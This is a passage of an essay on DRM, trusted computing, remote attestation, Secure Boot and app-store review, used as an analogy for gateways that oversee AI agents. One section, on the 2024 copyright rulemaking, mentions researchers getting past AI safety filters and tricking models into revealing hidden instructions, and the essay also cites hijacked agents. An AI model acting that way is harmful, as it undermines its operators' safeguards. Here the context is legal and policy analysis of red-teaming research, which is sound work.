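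Amazon had a respectable reason, since the copies were unauthorised. But a bookshop that had sold the same edition on paper could not have gone into its customers' homes to take it back. The limits on Amazon's power came only after it had used it and a customer had sued.

Customers can also lose their books when a publisher's service shuts down. When Microsoft closed its e-book store in 2019, it refunded customers, but the books they had bought stopped opening. Halderman and Felten had already described a similar risk for CDs, in a design where the software regularly fetches a signed list of permitted versions and blocks every protected disc if its own version is missing from the list or the list does not arrive. If the supplier went bankrupt, its customers could permanently lose access to their music. Neither of Sony BMG's suppliers tried this design.

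### What rights holders gained

A perfect digital copy costs almost nothing to make, so a customer who can copy a rental has in effect bought it at the rental price. DRM lets publishers make narrower and cheaper offers, such as a 48-hour rental, a library loan or a subscription whose downloads stop working when the customer stops paying. Congress accepted the argument that copyright owners would hesitate to put their work online without such protection.

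Licensed services have since grown very large. IFPI, the record industry's trade body, put worldwide revenue at $29.6 billion in 2024, about twice the level of a decade earlier, and counted 752 million users of paid subscription accounts. Netflix had over 300 million paying memberships by the end of that year. Contrary to early fears, people do pay for what they could copy, but these figures do not show how much of the growth came from copy protection. Low prices and convenience may explain most of it.

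Two studies measure the effect of DRM more directly. Laurina Zhang (2018) studied music downloads, using the different times at which the major record labels dropped DRM. She found that dropping it raised sales by about 10% overall and by about 30% for less popular albums, with no clear effect on bestsellers. William Volckmann (2024) studied 86 computer games protected by Denuvo and found evidence that DRM helps rights holders. A game lost about 20% of its revenue on average when hackers broke the protection in the first week after release, but the loss was close to zero when the protection lasted twelve weeks.

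So copy protection can be valuable to a publisher that makes most of its sales in the first weeks after release. That supports banning circumvention for a short period, but the ban lasts as long as the copyright does.

### The vote on web standards, 2017

Streaming sites once needed browser plug-ins to play protected films. In 2012 engineers from Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed a replacement to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. The replacement, Encrypted Media Extensions, gives web pages a standard way to carry messages between a licence server and the browser's decryption module, which remains proprietary.

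Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web and directed the W3C, argued that studios would use DRM with or without a standard. He said that if browsers did not support it, viewers would move to separate apps, which could collect more data about them than a module confined inside the browser. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, offered a compromise in which W3C members could have their standard if they promised not to use section 1201 against people who investigated security flaws or built compatible products. The members did not agree on such a promise.

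Berners-Lee approved the standard in July 2017, and the EFF appealed. In September the W3C's members upheld his decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions. The EFF resigned from the W3C on the day the standard was published.

The EFF's worry about new products turned out to have some basis. Samuel Maddock, who was building an open-source browser, asked Google for permission to use its decryption module, Widevine. Google refused in 2019, after about four months. Anyone could implement the published standard, but a browser without an approved module could not play the films. MCP's openness has a similar limit, because an agent that uses the protocol correctly still needs permission from whoever runs the gateway.

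### Research into AI systems and the 2024 rulemaking

In the rulemaking that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. Security companies and academics supported him and asked that the exemption cover "trustworthiness" more broadly, including discriminatory and other harmful outputs. They said that AI companies' account rules, rate limits and safety filters obstructed independent testing, and that fear of section 1201 made this worse. The opponents included AACS LA, which worried that the exemption might extend to disc players with AI features.

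The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, called the research valuable and probably non-infringing, but concluded that section 1201 was not the obstacle to it.

She considered the barriers one by one. A password system is clearly an access control, but most trial courts have held that logging in with valid credentials does not circumvent it, even when the user has no permission to use the system. A banned researcher who opens a new account therefore probably does not violate section 1201. Rate limits restrict how much users can do, whereas the statute describes measures that require users to supply something, such as a password. Safety filters let through an almost endless variety of prompts, and a prompt written to get past them goes through the same processing as any other.

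Her other reason was that an AI company can close a researcher's account regardless of what copyright law allows. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from films. He opened two more accounts and finished his project, and the record contained no sign that Midjourney had threatened him with section 1201. Researchers also concentrated on models they could download, because nobody could cut off their access to those.

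The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed this reasoning because it meant common research techniques do not by themselves break the law. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, agreed with most of the analysis but supported the exemption. It thought a researcher who tricked a model into revealing its hidden instructions would be circumventing an access control. A court could agree with the NTIA, because the Register's view does not bind judges and she described the evidence as thin.

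The refusal still stands. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office has sorted the latest requests into ten classes, with first comments due on 7 December 2026 and renewed exemptions starting in October 2027. It plans to renew all the existing exemptions without a full review except the one for repairing medical devices, which drew serious opposition. However, a federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that such repair is fair use, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*.

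Who grants exemptions may also change. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office and make the Register a presidential appointee. In *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, Mullin (2026) objected on the EFF's behalf that this would make the Office more political.

### Whom the rules protect

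Copy protection restrains a machine's owner for someone else's benefit, but a mediation layer for agents can protect the company that installs it, for example by stopping a hijacked agent from emailing salaries to a stranger. In that case the company has no reason to remove the layer, and the supplier doesn't need anything like Sony BMG's rootkit to keep it in place.

Copy protection also has to work everywhere to achieve its largest aim because, as Halderman and Felten pointed out, a single unprotected copy on a file-sharing network is enough to supply the whole world. This pushes publishers to seek control over every player and browser. A company's check on its own agents still works if other companies have none, so the safety argument for a universal layer is weaker than the publishers' argument for universal control.

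The layer resembles DRM much more closely once it contains a rule that the owner would not choose. If the supplier blocks rival mail tools, the customer will want to get around the block, and the supplier gains a reason to hide the rule or make the software hard to remove. The same layer may also protect against hijacked agents, so a customer who removes it to escape the block loses that protection. XCP's users did not face that choice, because the software did nothing for them.

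Code that can watch and block other programs needs deep access to the machine, and a flaw in it can give an attacker the same access. This lesson from Sony BMG's copy protection applies whether the rules favour the device's owner or someone else.

The law probably adds more to a supplier's power when the layer runs on the customer's computer than when it runs on the supplier's servers. A supplier that runs the layer on its own servers can shut out a customer without relying on section 1201, as AI companies already do with researchers. If the layer runs on the customer's computer, the customer could try to alter or remove it, and the supplier might then invoke the statute. The supplier would have to show that the layer controls access to a copyrighted work, as Blizzard did after Lexmark had failed to.

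## 1999 to 2026: Trusted computing and whose rules a machine enforces

A supplier whose checker runs on a customer's computer has a technical problem as well as a legal one, because the customer can alter the checker and then report that nothing has changed. Software alone can't detect this, since the customer controls all the software on the machine. The computer industry's answer is *trusted computing*, in which a small chip records which software started on the machine. The owner can't make the chip sign a false record.

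Intel, Microsoft, IBM, HP and Compaq founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in 1999 to agree on a standard for the chip now known as the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The alliance published its first specification in 2000 and became the Trusted Computing Group in 2003.

### How a machine proves what it is running

When the machine starts, a small piece of built-in code measures the next piece of software before running it. To measure software is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. The second piece then measures the third, and so on until the operating system is running. Each fingerprint goes to the chip, which mixes it into a number held in a register:

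new register value = H(old register value followed by the fingerprint)

Here H is the hash function. No command can set the register to a chosen value, and the register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts. If an attacker has replaced the program that loads the operating system, the replacement's fingerprint enters the register before the replacement runs, and the replacement cannot remove it afterwards.

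The chip can also *seal* data, encrypting it so that the chip will decrypt it only when the register holds a particular value. In *Trusted Computing* (2003), Seth Schoen, a technologist at the EFF, gave the example of a private diary. A virus might email the sealed diary to a stranger, but the stranger's computer could not decrypt it. If the virus altered the diary program, that program could no longer open the diary.

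*Remote attestation* gives another party cryptographic proof of which software a machine is running. Suppose a bank wants to check a customer's laptop. The bank sends a random number, and the chip signs that number together with the register values, using a key that never leaves the chip. The bank checks the signature and a certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The random number stops the customer from reusing an old report. The bank then compares the register values with its own list of acceptable ones and decides whether to let the customer log in.

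A fingerprint identifies a program but does not show whether it is safe. Whoever writes the bank's list makes that judgement and so sets the rule. An email provider could likewise accept AI agents' messages only from machines that prove they run an approved mediation layer. The agents' owners would then have little choice of layer, even though no law required them to install one.

### Palladium and the question of who decides

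In June 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a version of Windows due in 2004 that would combine a chip of this kind with changes to the processor, keyboard and display. Programs could keep data in *curtained memory*, which other programs and even the operating system could not read. A bank's program could use it to protect keys from a virus that had taken over Windows, and a film studio's program could use it to protect keys from the computer's owner. Ordinary software would still run outside the protected area.

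Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge (not the Anderson of the 1972 Air Force study), asked who would decide which software was acceptable. In *Cryptography and Competition Policy* (2003), he found two answers from the industry. The alliance's first specification suggested central certification by an industry consortium. After announcing Palladium, Microsoft said that suppliers of programs and content would each decide for themselves.

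Anderson thought the second answer could be worse for newcomers. The maker of a trusted version of Linux might need approval from many film studios and record companies in several countries, whereas under the first answer it could have sued a single certification authority. He expected only a few popular platforms to win approval, which would leave consumers with little choice even though no single firm controlled the rules.

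Richard Stallman, the founder of the Free Software Foundation, called the project "treacherous computing" because he thought its real purpose was to take effective control of a computer away from its owner. Anderson expected the benefits to go mainly to the companies that paid for the technology, as they had with digital mobile phones. Phone companies advertised encryption and authentication as protection for subscribers, but the main effect was to stop criminals from cloning phones and making calls at the companies' expense. Criminals turned to stealing phones instead, and customers paid for the stolen phones.

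### Anderson's lock-in argument

Anderson's main argument, which he also set out in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), was economic. He started from a result that the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian had popularised, that a software company's value is about equal to the total cost its customers would face in switching to a competitor. If the customers were worth more than that, a competitor could afford to pay their switching costs to win them over, and if they were worth less, the company could raise its prices without losing them.

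He gave a numerical example in *Economics*, a chapter in the 2020 edition of his textbook *Security Engineering*. A firm has 100 staff and has paid $150 each for copies of Microsoft Office, or $15,000 in all. LibreOffice, a competing program, is free. If installing it, retraining the staff and converting the files would cost less than $15,000, the firm switches. If all this would cost more, Microsoft raises its price. The price therefore settles where

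price per copy × number of copies = total cost of switching

Sealed documents raise the cost of switching software. Anderson's 2003 example was a law firm whose clients send it confidential files that only certain partners may open. To move those files to another company's software, the firm would need permission from every client. Suppose the firm has 100 staff and 1,000 clients, and spends $15 of staff time on each request. Its switching cost rises from $15,000 to $30,000, and Microsoft can charge $300 a copy. Some clients will have fallen out with the firm and may refuse. The firm might need their files to defend itself against a malpractice claim, so it would have to keep the old system running beside the new one. Anderson concluded that if Microsoft could make switching twice as hard, the value of its software business should double.

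The equation assumes the firm likes both programs equally, but many firms would pay extra for Office even if switching cost nothing. Varian, whom Anderson quoted, also thought lock-in does less harm where companies compete hard for the first sale. For example, printer makers that expect large profits on cartridges cut printer prices to win customers, which offsets some of what buyers later overpay. Varian was more worried about concentrated markets such as operating systems. By the same reasoning, lock-in to an agent gateway should do less harm while many suppliers compete for new customers, provided those customers consider the cost of leaving before they sign.

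Office prices later fell, which fits the theory because Google Docs had made switching cheaper. The previous edition of Anderson's textbook had put the price at $500 in the same example, and by 2019 he found standalone copies from $59.99. Microsoft released controls of the kind he had described for confidential documents, and companies use their successors, but sealed files did not become the normal way for firms to exchange documents. In 2006 Office's main file format became a published standard. By 2020 Anderson saw a new form of lock-in, in which the cloud provider looks after all of a customer's data. A supplier that hosts an agent gateway, along with the customer's keys and logs, is in the same position even without a trusted computing chip.

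American cable television is a clearer case of security technology locking in its buyers. *Information Security Economics* describes a study by Lookabaugh and Sicker of cable operators that were tied to the suppliers of their set-top boxes. The operators had largely negotiated away the direct costs of lock-in when they chose a supplier. But the two suppliers had little reason to improve their platforms, and cable fell behind the internet. A company that gets a good price for an agent gateway could still fall behind if its supplier has little reason to improve the product.

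### The prediction of remote censorship

Anderson also predicted that trusted computing would let people delete documents from other people's machines. A music player might regularly download a blacklist and delete the songs on it. He expected courts to use this power, at first to remove child pornography and later in libel and copyright cases. Eventually, a dictator's secret police might delete everything a dissident had written, wherever it was stored. He called the infrastructure a single point of control and compared it to making everyone use the same bank or lawyer.

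Owners could always switch the chip off, but they would lose the keys to their sealed files, and Anderson thought this might make switching it off intolerable by 2008.

In 2009 Amazon remotely deleted Orwell's novels from Kindles, the kind of deletion he had feared. Amazon needed only a device that followed instructions from its servers, not remote attestation. The forecast was wrong on PCs. The industry never built a worldwide blacklist of documents, and in 2008 people could still switch the chip off and lose very little.

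### A reply from IBM

David Safford, an IBM researcher who said he was giving his own views, answered an earlier version of Anderson's FAQ in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002). He checked his comments on a machine that had the chip and ran both Windows and Linux. He wrote that the chip accepts requests and returns answers but cannot control what the computer runs. He also wrote that the specification contained no list of approved hardware or revoked serial numbers. According to Safford, IBM's chips did not support proving to a third party that a machine had an approved chip, because no customer had asked for this, and owners could disable or unplug the chip.

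Safford thought Anderson had confused the chip with Palladium and with copy protection. The chip's designers wanted to protect the owner's keys from viruses and other outside attacks. They had not tried to make it resist an owner with laboratory equipment, which copy protection would require. Safford considered copy protection "stupid", but he argued that encryption, like the chip, has good and bad uses, and that people had rightly refused to ban it.

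He was right about the chip, which the revised FAQ of August 2003 described as a passive component that stores measurements, though Anderson presented this as a change in the design. But a passive chip can still support a strict rule, because the refusal comes from the bank or film studio that receives the report of those measurements. An enforcement point for AI agents could work the same way, with an innocuous component on the company's machine and refusals from someone else's server.

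The two men also disagreed about physical attacks. Anderson wrote that the early versions would be vulnerable to anyone who could read the data passing between the chip and the processor. Safford replied that private keys never leave the chip unencrypted. That is true of the chip's own keys, but Windows can't use a disk key until the chip has unsealed it and sent it to the processor. In 2024 a researcher known as stacksmashing read such a key from an older Lenovo laptop in under a minute, with equipment that cost less than $10. Anderson had also predicted that the chip's functions would move into the main processor. They have in many newer PCs, which prevents this attack.

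### Owner override

Schoen proposed a compromise called *owner override*. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) carried an early outline, and Schoen developed the idea the next year. An owner physically present at the machine could make it sign any report the owner chose. A virus could not do this, so if one altered the customer's banking software, the bank would still receive an accurate report and could block the login. But a customer who had deliberately installed a different browser could send a report that named the bank's preferred one.

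Even without a chip to enforce it, some banks' websites already insisted on Microsoft's browser, and customers who used other browsers set them to impersonate it. Schoen worried that attestation would make this impersonation impossible. He also worried about Samba, free software that imitates a Windows file server, because Windows computers could demand an attestation and refuse to connect to it. Supporters of the existing design replied that nobody had to send an attestation. Schoen answered that a service people depend on can refuse everyone who doesn't. He later wrote, in comments on Intel's policy for its own version of the technology, that companies could abuse it even if owners had to opt in.

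Edward Felten thought the main drawback of trusted computing was that people lost control over their own computers. In Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing*, he wrote that owner override would largely remove this drawback and keep most of the security benefits.

The objection to owner override is that a report the owner can falsify gives no protection against the owner. Schoen wrote that online games could not then use attestation to keep out cheats. SETI@home, a project that analysed radio signals on volunteers' computers, could not be sure that the volunteers were running its program honestly, and film studios could not rely on a player to enforce their rules. Schoen accepted these losses because ordinary PCs had never offered such guarantees. *Give TCPA an Owner Override* reported that the alliance's member companies did not accept the losses and had so far resisted override.

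Games are the harder case for Schoen, because honest players benefit when the game can check everyone else's machine. Owner override lets owners bypass rules that protect other people as well as rules that serve only a supplier.

The owner of a machine running AI agents would usually be a company, and Schoen's design lets a company enforce its policy on employees who use its machines. The company could override a supplier's rule against rival mail tools, but its employees and agents could not override the company's own rules. However, a bank that received a payment order from one of the company's agents could no longer rely on a report that a spending limit was in force.

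Another possibility was a law against the misuse of attestation. A comparison published by Stanford CIS (2003), a law-school centre on internet policy, left open whether such a law or the override was better. Its author noted that a company can easily hide an anti-competitive motive behind a security justification, and guessed that lawyers would tend to prefer a legal rule and technologists the override. The law did help Samba, because a European antitrust case led Microsoft to agree in 2007 to give Samba's developers the technical documentation they needed, and the program still works with Windows.

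### What people used the chips for

Microsoft never released Palladium in the form it had announced. Disk encryption was the part that reached most people. BitLocker, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista in 2007, uses the chip to seal the key that unlocks a computer's disk. A thief who moves the disk to another machine, or starts the laptop from a different operating system, can't get the key from the chip. That protection is close to what Safford said the chip was for.

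Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires a TPM. On many home computers, Windows stores a copy of the disk's recovery key in the owner's Microsoft account. In 2025 Microsoft complied with a warrant and gave the FBI the recovery keys for three laptops in a fraud investigation in Guam. The chips worked as designed, but Microsoft's central copies of the keys gave access to the data without the TPMs.

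Remote attestation was slower to spread on PCs. Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer, gave the practical reasons in *A short introduction to TPMs*. At the time, no public authority would certify that a key belonged to a genuine TPM chip, many computers were sold without a chip, and many chips lacked the necessary certificate. PCs also vary so much in their firmware, drivers and updates that a bank would struggle to list every acceptable combination. Companies could use attestation on machines they had bought themselves, and cloud operators used it to check their own servers.

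Computer games eventually made trusted computing more common. *Valorant* has required a TPM on Windows 11 since 2021, and *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* (2025) added remote attestation through a Microsoft service. The checks are meant to stop cheating, but they also shut out honest players who would rather use Linux.

### Secure Boot and Microsoft's signature

A TPM only records software, and a separate feature called *Secure Boot* blocks it. The machine's firmware holds a list of certificates and starts only software signed with a matching key. This stops malware that would otherwise load before Windows and hide from antivirus programs. In 2012, Microsoft required Secure Boot on PCs certified for Windows 8.

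Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) contrasted two ways of building such a check. The machine can come with a fixed list of signers and start only software they have signed, or it can let the owner choose which signers to trust. PCs ended up somewhere between the two. Microsoft's Windows 8 rules required makers of ordinary PCs to let owners switch Secure Boot off or install their own keys, but prohibited an off switch on devices with ARM processors. From Windows 10 on, PC makers could decide whether to offer the switch.

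Most large Linux distributions wanted to start on a new PC without changing its settings, so they asked Microsoft to sign a small program called shim. Shim contains the distribution's own key and uses it to check the rest of the system. An owner at the machine can add more keys. Linux still runs on PCs with Secure Boot, which many Linux users had feared would shut it out, but it usually depends on a competitor's signature to start.

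The arrangement failed in August 2024. A Windows security update made PCs refuse old versions of a Linux start-up program, for the good reason that they had a known security flaw. Microsoft had meant to exempt computers that run both Windows and Linux, but its software failed to recognise some of them, and Linux would no longer start on them. Owners could get around the problem by temporarily switching off Secure Boot and deleting the new rule, but they had to wait nine months, until May 2025, for Microsoft to release a full fix.

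Microsoft's original certificates date from 2011, and two of the three main ones expired in June 2026. One is used to verify shim and other software from outside Microsoft, and the other to authorise changes to the lists of permitted and forbidden software. The third, which covers Windows itself, expired in October. Computers normally still start after the certificates expire, including those running a copy of Linux signed under the old certificate, because firmware generally ignores the dates when it checks a signature.

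A PC that has only the 2011 certificates rejects a new version of shim signed only under the 2023 replacements, and it can't accept new entries on the forbidden list that depend on the replacement key. Microsoft has been distributing the new certificates through Windows Update. But replacing the certificate that controls the lists also requires a signature from the PC's manufacturer, which may never provide one if it has closed or stopped supporting the model. Computers that run only Linux depend on updates from the manufacturer or the distribution. An owner who gets no update can still install other keys or switch Secure Boot off, if the firmware allows it.

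The certificates show that a checker can keep working even when its rules can no longer be updated. An agent layer with signed rules would have the same weakness if the supplier lost its signing key or went out of business.

### Play Integrity and alternative versions of Android

The fears of 2003 came closer to reality on phones. When a customer opens a banking app on an Android phone, the app can use a Google service called Play Integrity to ask whether the phone is genuine. Google's software gathers evidence, which on newer phones includes a report signed by secure hardware. Google's servers return a verdict, and the bank decides whether to let the customer continue. (Google's registration rules for developers concern which apps a phone will install, whereas Play Integrity concerns which phones an app will accept.)

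Banks have good reason to want this, since criminals use altered apps and automated phones to commit fraud. But Google's standard "device integrity" verdict requires software that Google has certified, and certification involves commercial terms as well as security tests. GrapheneOS, an alternative version of Android designed for security, fails the verdict because Google has not certified it, even though the phone's hardware can prove that the system is unaltered. A certified phone can pass even after years without a security update. Google's stricter verdict requires an update within the past year on recent versions of Android, but GrapheneOS fails that too, even when fully up to date.

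An app's developers can avoid Google's verdict by checking the hardware report themselves. The GrapheneOS project publishes the information they need, and some banks have added support for GrapheneOS. But the project has to persuade banks one at a time, a difficulty Anderson predicted for a trusted version of Linux. Most banks use Google's verdict because it is less work.

Phones also lacked most of the obstacles that Garrett had found on PCs. A phone's manufacturer chooses both the hardware and the operating system, so there are far fewer combinations to approve. The manufacturer can also install the necessary keys in the factory. Google already had its own software on nearly every certified Android phone outside China. An agent layer built into an operating system would start with similar advantages.

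### The browser proposal of 2023

In 2023 four Google engineers proposed a similar check for the web, called Web Environment Integrity. A website could ask a browser for a signed verdict on whether the visitor's device and software were genuine, issued by an outside party such as the maker of the operating system. One purpose was to show advertisers that people, not bots, were viewing their ads. Twenty years earlier, Schoen had warned that websites might use attestation to require visitors to run software that displayed advertising.

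The engineers knew that websites might turn away everyone without an approved browser. To discourage this, they considered withholding the verdict at random from a small share of visitors. A website that required a verdict would then lose some customers with approved browsers too. Owner override protects the owner's choice by allowing false reports, whereas this plan would have kept every report accurate and given websites a reason to admit visitors without one. The engineers had not decided whether to include it.

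Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi, which make competing browsers, opposed the proposal. Google dropped it in November 2023 and turned to a narrower version for web content shown inside Android apps. Apple had introduced a similar system in 2022. It lets a website confirm that a visitor is using a genuine Apple device instead of showing the usual puzzle for detecting bots. Apple's system attracted much less protest, perhaps because visitors with other devices can still get in by solving the puzzle.

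## 2008 to 2026: App stores and the power to approve software

Websites can use attestation to turn a device away, but app stores act earlier by controlling what people can install on it. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008 with about 500 apps. For more than fifteen years, ordinary iPhone owners had no other approved source of apps.

### How an app reaches an iPhone

Suppose a developer has written a calendar app. She pays Apple $99 a year to join its developer programme, gets a certificate for signing her code and submits the app. Apple's software scans it, and an employee tries it and checks it against Apple's published guidelines. If it passes, Apple signs it. An iPhone runs a program only if its signature traces back to Apple, and altering the app after approval breaks the signature.

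The guidelines also limit developers to the functions that Apple has documented for them, although Apple's own apps can use others. Some functions need an *entitlement*, a permission written into the app's signature, and Apple grants the more sensitive entitlements case by case. The phone separately confines each app to its own files and asks the owner before giving it access to the camera or location. Those two protections do not depend on anyone having reviewed the app.

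Developers who sell digital goods in an app, such as a subscription or a costume in a game, have generally had to use Apple's payment system. Apple keeps 30% of the price, though since 2021 it has kept only 15% from most small developers. For years, Apple also barred developers from using their apps to tell customers that they could pay less elsewhere.

Apple can withdraw its approval later. Removing an app from the store stops new downloads and updates but usually leaves installed copies working. Revoking the certificate used to sign an app can stop installed copies from opening. In January 2019 journalists found that Facebook had used a certificate meant for its own staff's apps to give outsiders a program that monitored their phone use. Apple revoked the certificate because Facebook had broken its rules, but this also disabled unrelated internal apps, including those employees used for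 shuttle buses and lunch menus. Apple restored the company's access within about a day.

Apple reviewed 7.77 million submissions in 2024 and rejected 1.93 million, about a quarter, according to its transparency report. It has said that its review team has more than 500 people. If 500 reviewers each spent 40 hours a week only on reviews, they would have about eight minutes for each submission.

### Safety rules and business rules

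In 2018 Apple added Screen Time, a feature that lets parents limit a child's phone use. Over the following year Apple removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most popular independent apps for the same purpose, by the *New York Times*'s count. Apple said that several of them relied on a technology that companies use to manage their employees' phones, and that this could expose a child's location and browsing to the app's maker. The risk was real, but Apple had accepted such apps for years before it had a competing product, and in June 2019 it changed its guidelines to let them use the technology under conditions. A developer whose app was refused could not have told whether Apple was protecting children's privacy, its own product, or both.

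Sometimes a platform owner blocks an update for an openly commercial reason, and weaker security is a side effect. In June 2020 Apple approved an email app called HEY, then refused an update that fixed bugs because customers could not subscribe through Apple's payment system. Later that month Apple promised to stop delaying bug fixes over breaches of its guidelines, except for legal issues. The owner of an agent gateway could make the same promise, so that a dispute over fees would not delay an urgent repair to a mail tool.

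Apple publishes the number of rejections under each main heading of its guidelines, such as safety, business and performance. These counts are less useful than they could be because Apple chooses the heading for each rejection, and the rule about undocumented functions comes under performance. Apple also says it rejected more than 43,000 submissions in 2024, about 2% of all rejections, for hidden or undocumented features. This is probably the category closest to deliberately concealed malware. Apple rejected more than 400,000 submissions for privacy violations and more than 320,000 for spam, copying or misleading users. Many of these rejections also protect users, but nobody can tell from the totals whether Apple treated its competitors fairly.

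### What courts and regulators decided about fees

In August 2020 Epic Games added its own, cheaper payment option to the game *Fortnite*. Apple and Google removed the game from their stores, and Epic sued both companies.

In September 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in the Apple case that Epic had not proved Apple was an illegal monopolist, but that Apple had broken California's unfair competition law by stopping developers from telling customers about other ways to pay. She ordered Apple to allow links to outside payment pages. The order survived the appeals, which ended in January 2024.

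Apple then allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on purchases customers made within a week of following a link. A developer who also paid a bank about 3% to process the card saved nothing. On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in contempt for deliberately defying her order, banned any commission on such purchases and referred the matter to federal prosecutors.

Her ruling drew on internal documents. Apple had put a full-screen warning in front of the links. While employees were drafting an earlier version, one recommended the phrase "external website" because it "sounds scary, so execs will love it". A customer would have taken the warning for security advice. Staff had also valued it as a deterrent, which became public only through a lawsuit and a judge's order to disclose internal messages.

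In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the contempt finding but told the judge to reconsider the ban on commissions (Bloomberg Government, *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic*, 2025). According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Apple may recover only costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to coordinate the handover to an outside site. The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal but limited its review to one legal question (iClarified, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling*, 2026). Apple argues that a court should not punish it for violating the "spirit" of an order (Law360, *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*). In late November, 32 states, the District of Columbia, Spotify and Microsoft sided with Epic (Levytam, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*,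 2026). The Court has not yet ruled, more than five years after the original judgment.

Epic did better against Google, even though Android already let people install apps from other sources. The jury heard about Google's deals with phone makers and game developers to discourage rival stores, and in December 2023 it found that Google had illegally monopolised app distribution and payments on Android. Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival stores inside its own store, Google Play, and to give them access to Google Play's catalogue of apps. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order in July 2025. In November the two companies proposed a settlement that would change the order by lowering fees and creating a registration scheme for rival stores.

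The European Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for restricting how developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside the store. Apple appealed.

In October 2025 the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal found that Apple had abused its dominant position by shutting out competition and charging unfair prices. Rachael Kent, an academic, had brought the claim on behalf of about 36 million iPhone and iPad users. The tribunal estimated that a fair commission for distributing apps would have been 17.5%, and that developers had passed half of the overcharge on to customers. With a 30% commission, the overcharge on a £10 app would be £1.25, of which the customer would pay about 62p. Total damages could reach £1.5 billion. Apple said it would appeal.

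The owner of a layer that checks every purchase an AI agent makes could charge sellers a similar commission, because it could refuse any purchase if the seller didn't pay.

### What they decided about security

None of these decisions found app review useless. Gonzalez Rogers accepted in 2021 that central distribution made iPhones safer, mainly by protecting people from being tricked into installing harmful apps. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2023 that security and privacy were legitimate reasons for Apple's restrictions.

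The trial also produced evidence that the review was weaker than Apple's advertising implied. Eric Friedman, who ran an anti-fraud team at Apple, had compared the review process to bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight. Other emails concerned XcodeGhost, a 2015 attack in which altered copies of Apple's programming tool were put on Chinese file-sharing sites. Developers who used these copies built malicious code into their apps without knowing it. More than 2,500 infected apps went through the same review process, which missed the problem each time, and about 128 million people downloaded them.

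Epic pointed to the Mac as an alternative. Mac owners can install software from any website, but by default the computer checks that Apple has scanned it for malware, a process called *notarisation*. Gonzalez Rogers thought Apple could in principle combine human review with freer distribution, but the appeals court held that Epic had not shown how this would work or how Apple would be paid for it. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, testified that the Mac had an unacceptable amount of malware. His testimony is more believable because it was awkward for Apple, though Macs also differ from phones in how much freedom they give each program.

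The British tribunal was less persuaded by the security defence, and did not accept that excluding every other store was necessary or proportionate to the benefits Apple claimed. In the Google case, Donato allowed Google to screen rival stores and their apps for security, but if a developer objected, Google had to prove that the measure was strictly necessary and narrowly tailored. A three-member technical committee would consider such disputes first. Epic and Google would each choose one member, and those two would choose the third.

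Donato's arrangement is the more useful precedent for agent layers. It keeps the security check but makes the owner justify a refusal to someone it did not appoint. But the committee would need enough technical evidence to judge each case, and the owner usually holds it.

### The Digital Markets Act and Apple's notarisation

The EU put a similar burden on large platforms by statute. Its Digital Markets Act, which became law in 2022, applies to *gatekeepers*, firms that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The Act presumes that a firm is a gatekeeper if it meets thresholds for size and reach. The firm must have had at least €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover for three years or a market value of at least €75 billion. Its service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU for three years. In September 2023 the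 Commission designated six gatekeepers, including Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Since March 2024 those gatekeepers have had to let people install apps and app stores from other firms. They may still take measures to stop such software from endangering the device or its operating system, but they must justify those measures and show that they are strictly necessary and proportionate. Apple's fine concerned a separate provision on links to outside offers. Article 6(7) of the Act requires gatekeepers to share access to a device's functions, which matters to makers of AI assistants. Fines can reach 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

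Apple opened iPhones in the EU to other app stores, but developers must still submit every app to Apple for notarisation, even if they sell it only through a rival store. On iPhones this includes a human review as well as an automated scan. Apple says it looks for malware, fraud and apps that do not work as described, and leaves content and business models to the rival store. Under its original terms, Apple also charged developers €0.50 for each user's first installation of an app in a year, after the first million. The developer of an app with three million such installations a year would therefore owe Apple €1 million, even if the app did not use Apple's store.

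Critics of notarisation, including free-software groups, object that every rival store still depends on Apple's signature. Some of Apple's decisions support this objection. In July 2024 Epic submitted its own store for notarisation and said that Apple had refused it twice because its "Install" button and a label looked too much like Apple's. Apple then approved the store but asked Epic to change them later. Confusing buttons can help a fraudster, but users were unlikely to mistake Epic's store for Apple's. In 2025 Apple withdrew notarisation from iTorrent, a file-sharing app available through the rival store AltStore, citing rules on government sanctions that may have been binding on Apple but were unrelated to malware.

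When the Commission opened an investigation into Apple's terms in June 2024, it left out notarisation but said it was still examining how Apple checks apps and rival stores. The limits of a proportionate security check under the Act are therefore unsettled. The same question would arise for an agent layer if a regulator made its owner admit competing tools but let the owner keep a safety test for them.

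### Governments use the same gate

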